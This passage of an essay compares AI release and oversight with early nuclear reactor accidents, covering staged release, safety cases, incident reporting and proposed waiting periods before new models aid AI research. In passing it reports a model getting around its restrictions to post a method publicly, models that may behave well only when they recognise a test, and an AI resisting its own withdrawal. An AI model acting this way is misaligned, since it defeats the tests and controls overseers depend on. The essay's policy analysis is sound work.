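Changes made after a review matter even more for AI than they did for reactors. SL-1's operators raised its power by more than half without a new review by the AEC's hazards staff. AI developers can change a system prompt in minutes. The faults in Grok and Claude Code came from changes to the software and instructions around a model, so reviewers who approve only the model would miss faults like these.

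### What is different about software

Reactor designers could calculate much of what they needed to know, including the physics of Fort St. Vrain's core. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate how a model will behave, so they rely mainly on tests. This makes them more likely than reactor designers to miss something, even if they are just as careful.

Distance protected the public from SL-1 and a steel building protected it from Fermi 1, but a chatbot has neither barrier. A reactor fault affects one site, while a fault in a model is present in every copy, and OpenAI's April 2025 update went out to a service with about 500 million weekly users. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that having access to a new product is different from relying on it, because people take time to change their habits. That is a good argument that new uses in hospitals or courts will spread slowly, but it does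 not apply when a company changes a product that people already depend on.

Each new version of an AI model is also partly a first-of-a-kind system. Fort St. Vrain's staff had fifteen years to learn how one plant behaved, but OpenAI had already started training its next model when it found out why its models kept mentioning goblins.

The control rod tests at Fort St. Vrain were misleading because the staff ran them in the wrong conditions, and better conditions might have exposed the fault. A control rod cannot detect that it is being tested, but *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* argues that leading AI models probably can, and that future ones will be able to tell whether they could really escape or take over. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, more of the same tests will not help. The developer has to make tests that the model cannot distinguish from real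 use, or find out how the model works internally.

Developers can withdraw and correct software far more quickly than anyone can repair a reactor. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. The staff at Fermi 1 needed eleven months to find the metal plate that had blocked the coolant, and nearly four years to restart the reactor. Developers can also rerun a failure, whereas the staff at Fermi 1 could not repeat the accident of 5 October 1966 even roughly. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place, and caught considerably more of the bad actions. The replays were not exact, because the model does not always make the same choices.

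Withdrawing a model does not undo what it has already done. During OpenAI's internal testing, the long-running model got around its restrictions and posted a new training method on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. This did no harm, but stealing data or damaging a computer system would have. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI that would prevent its own withdrawal.

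### Release in stages

OpenAI says that if a model becomes too risky for general release, it may give only trusted users access or run the model in a restricted setting. It might also release tools the model has developed while keeping the model itself private. The AEC took a similar approach with Fermi 1, whose first licence limited the reactor to 1 megawatt.

A small release can reveal fairly rare faults. If a fault appears in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which reaches 95 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 will probably turn up within 30,000. Few faults are so rare that finding them takes hundreds of millions of users. But someone must recognise the fault, and the trial users must resemble the eventual ones. A short trial also won't reveal harm that builds up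 over months, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot.

Raising the power in steps worked well at Fort St. Vrain because the staff could fix the swings in core temperature before running the plant at full power. The staff at Fermi 1 also raised the power in steps, but they went on to the next step without explaining the high temperature readings. An AI developer could avoid that mistake by delaying the next stage while any result remains unexplained, even if the average scores are good.

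Safeguards can also encourage a company to release a system too soon. Hatz describes a model of a technology race by Stafford and colleagues (2022) in which spending on safety can increase the overall risk, because developers then release less mature systems earlier.

### Safety cases and incident reports

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes that AI developers make one before they begin development, under a licensing scheme like those for aircraft, medicines and reactors. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that safety cases now transfer easily from nuclear energy to AI, but warns against following a set procedure mechanically.

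The hazards reports of the 1950s were early safety cases, and they were weakest on faults that nobody had thought of. A developer who writes a safety case before training a model will know even less about the model than PRDC knew about Fermi 1 in 1956. The case would be more useful if it listed its assumptions and the observations that would contradict them. At SL-1, such a list would have paired the assumption about how the boron would disappear with the control rod positions that would contradict it. A safety case for AI should also lapse when the developer makes a major change to the model, its instructions or the tools it can use.

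Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that safety cases can set the pace of AI development at present. He would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. He expects any decision to block a model to be a disputed judgement because the science of risk assessment is so immature, though he still wants the government to be able to make such decisions. The AEC had similar trouble with the word "credible", and Oak Ridge was still trying to avoid arguments about it in 1973. A limit on computing power is easier to state, but it doesn't show whether a particular model is safe.

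Amodei wants the law to require companies to disclose serious incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor also support mandatory reporting, which they think would help no matter what AI turns out to be like. They note that the public AI Incident Database relies on news reports and so includes only what journalists choose to cover.

The most useful warnings at the reactors were minor problems: bowed strips, slightly hot sodium, and two pairs of rods that failed and then worked the next time. But requiring AI developers to report every problem would overwhelm the regulator. Anthropic alone recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times. A better rule might cover recurring faults and behaviour that the developer cannot explain, even when nobody has been hurt.

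Amodei also proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. Oak Ridge's monitoring did not keep Fort St. Vrain's rods from sticking, so the evaluators would need a way to stop the work if the company ignored them.

Mowshowitz (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026) agrees with Amodei that a company should remain liable for harm even if it has followed the rules. SL-1 supports this view, because the Board of Investigation held the operator responsible even though the AEC's Idaho office had allowed the reactor to run at higher power.

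### A wait before the next model

AI companies use their models to help build better ones, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet build its successor without people, but may be able to soon. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress so that work on the risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

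*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei, who calls the wait before a new model is used for AI research "a control rod" for automating that research. The wait is more like delayed neutrons, which slow the growth of a chain reaction enough for people to keep up but do not stop it. Without a wait, a company that puts a new model to work on research every 60 days would go through about six generations a year. A 60-day wait would cut that to three, and a 14-day wait to about five.

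That simple count exaggerates the effect, because researchers keep working with the previous model in the meantime. Delayed neutrons no longer slow the rise in power once a reactor is prompt critical. Similarly, a wait would do little to slow research if the models already in use were good enough to keep speeding it up. Amodei's separate proposal to let the government block training is more like a control rod.

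The table gives estimates of how much the waits would delay three milestones. Lifland's are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

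Both sets of estimates come from models built by the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland writes for, so they are not independent. They suggest the wait would gain months, whereas Amodei wrote in his September essay about the benefits of an extra year or two.

Anthropic has also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. But the company says the delay helped it move staff to security work and fix many of those 18,000 issues, a benefit that his estimate leaves out.

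Some critics want AI companies to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The reactor record does little to settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on what China would do and on whether a first failure could leave no chance to recover.

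These AI cases are more useful for judging how long a wait should be. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within five days, but Anthropic took 44 days to finish fixing its three bugs of August 2025, and OpenAI took about four months to trace the cause of the goblins. Fourteen days would have been enough for only the first. The faults in all three cases were found through use. Amodei's proposal restricts only research on making future models more capable, so a company could still study a new model in ordinary work during the wait.

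The wait would still end after 90 days unless the agency extended it, and a company could reach that point with its questions unanswered. The Fermi 1 staff restarted their reactor in that position. The rule should therefore also require the company to explain any serious anomaly before it uses the model to help develop the next one.
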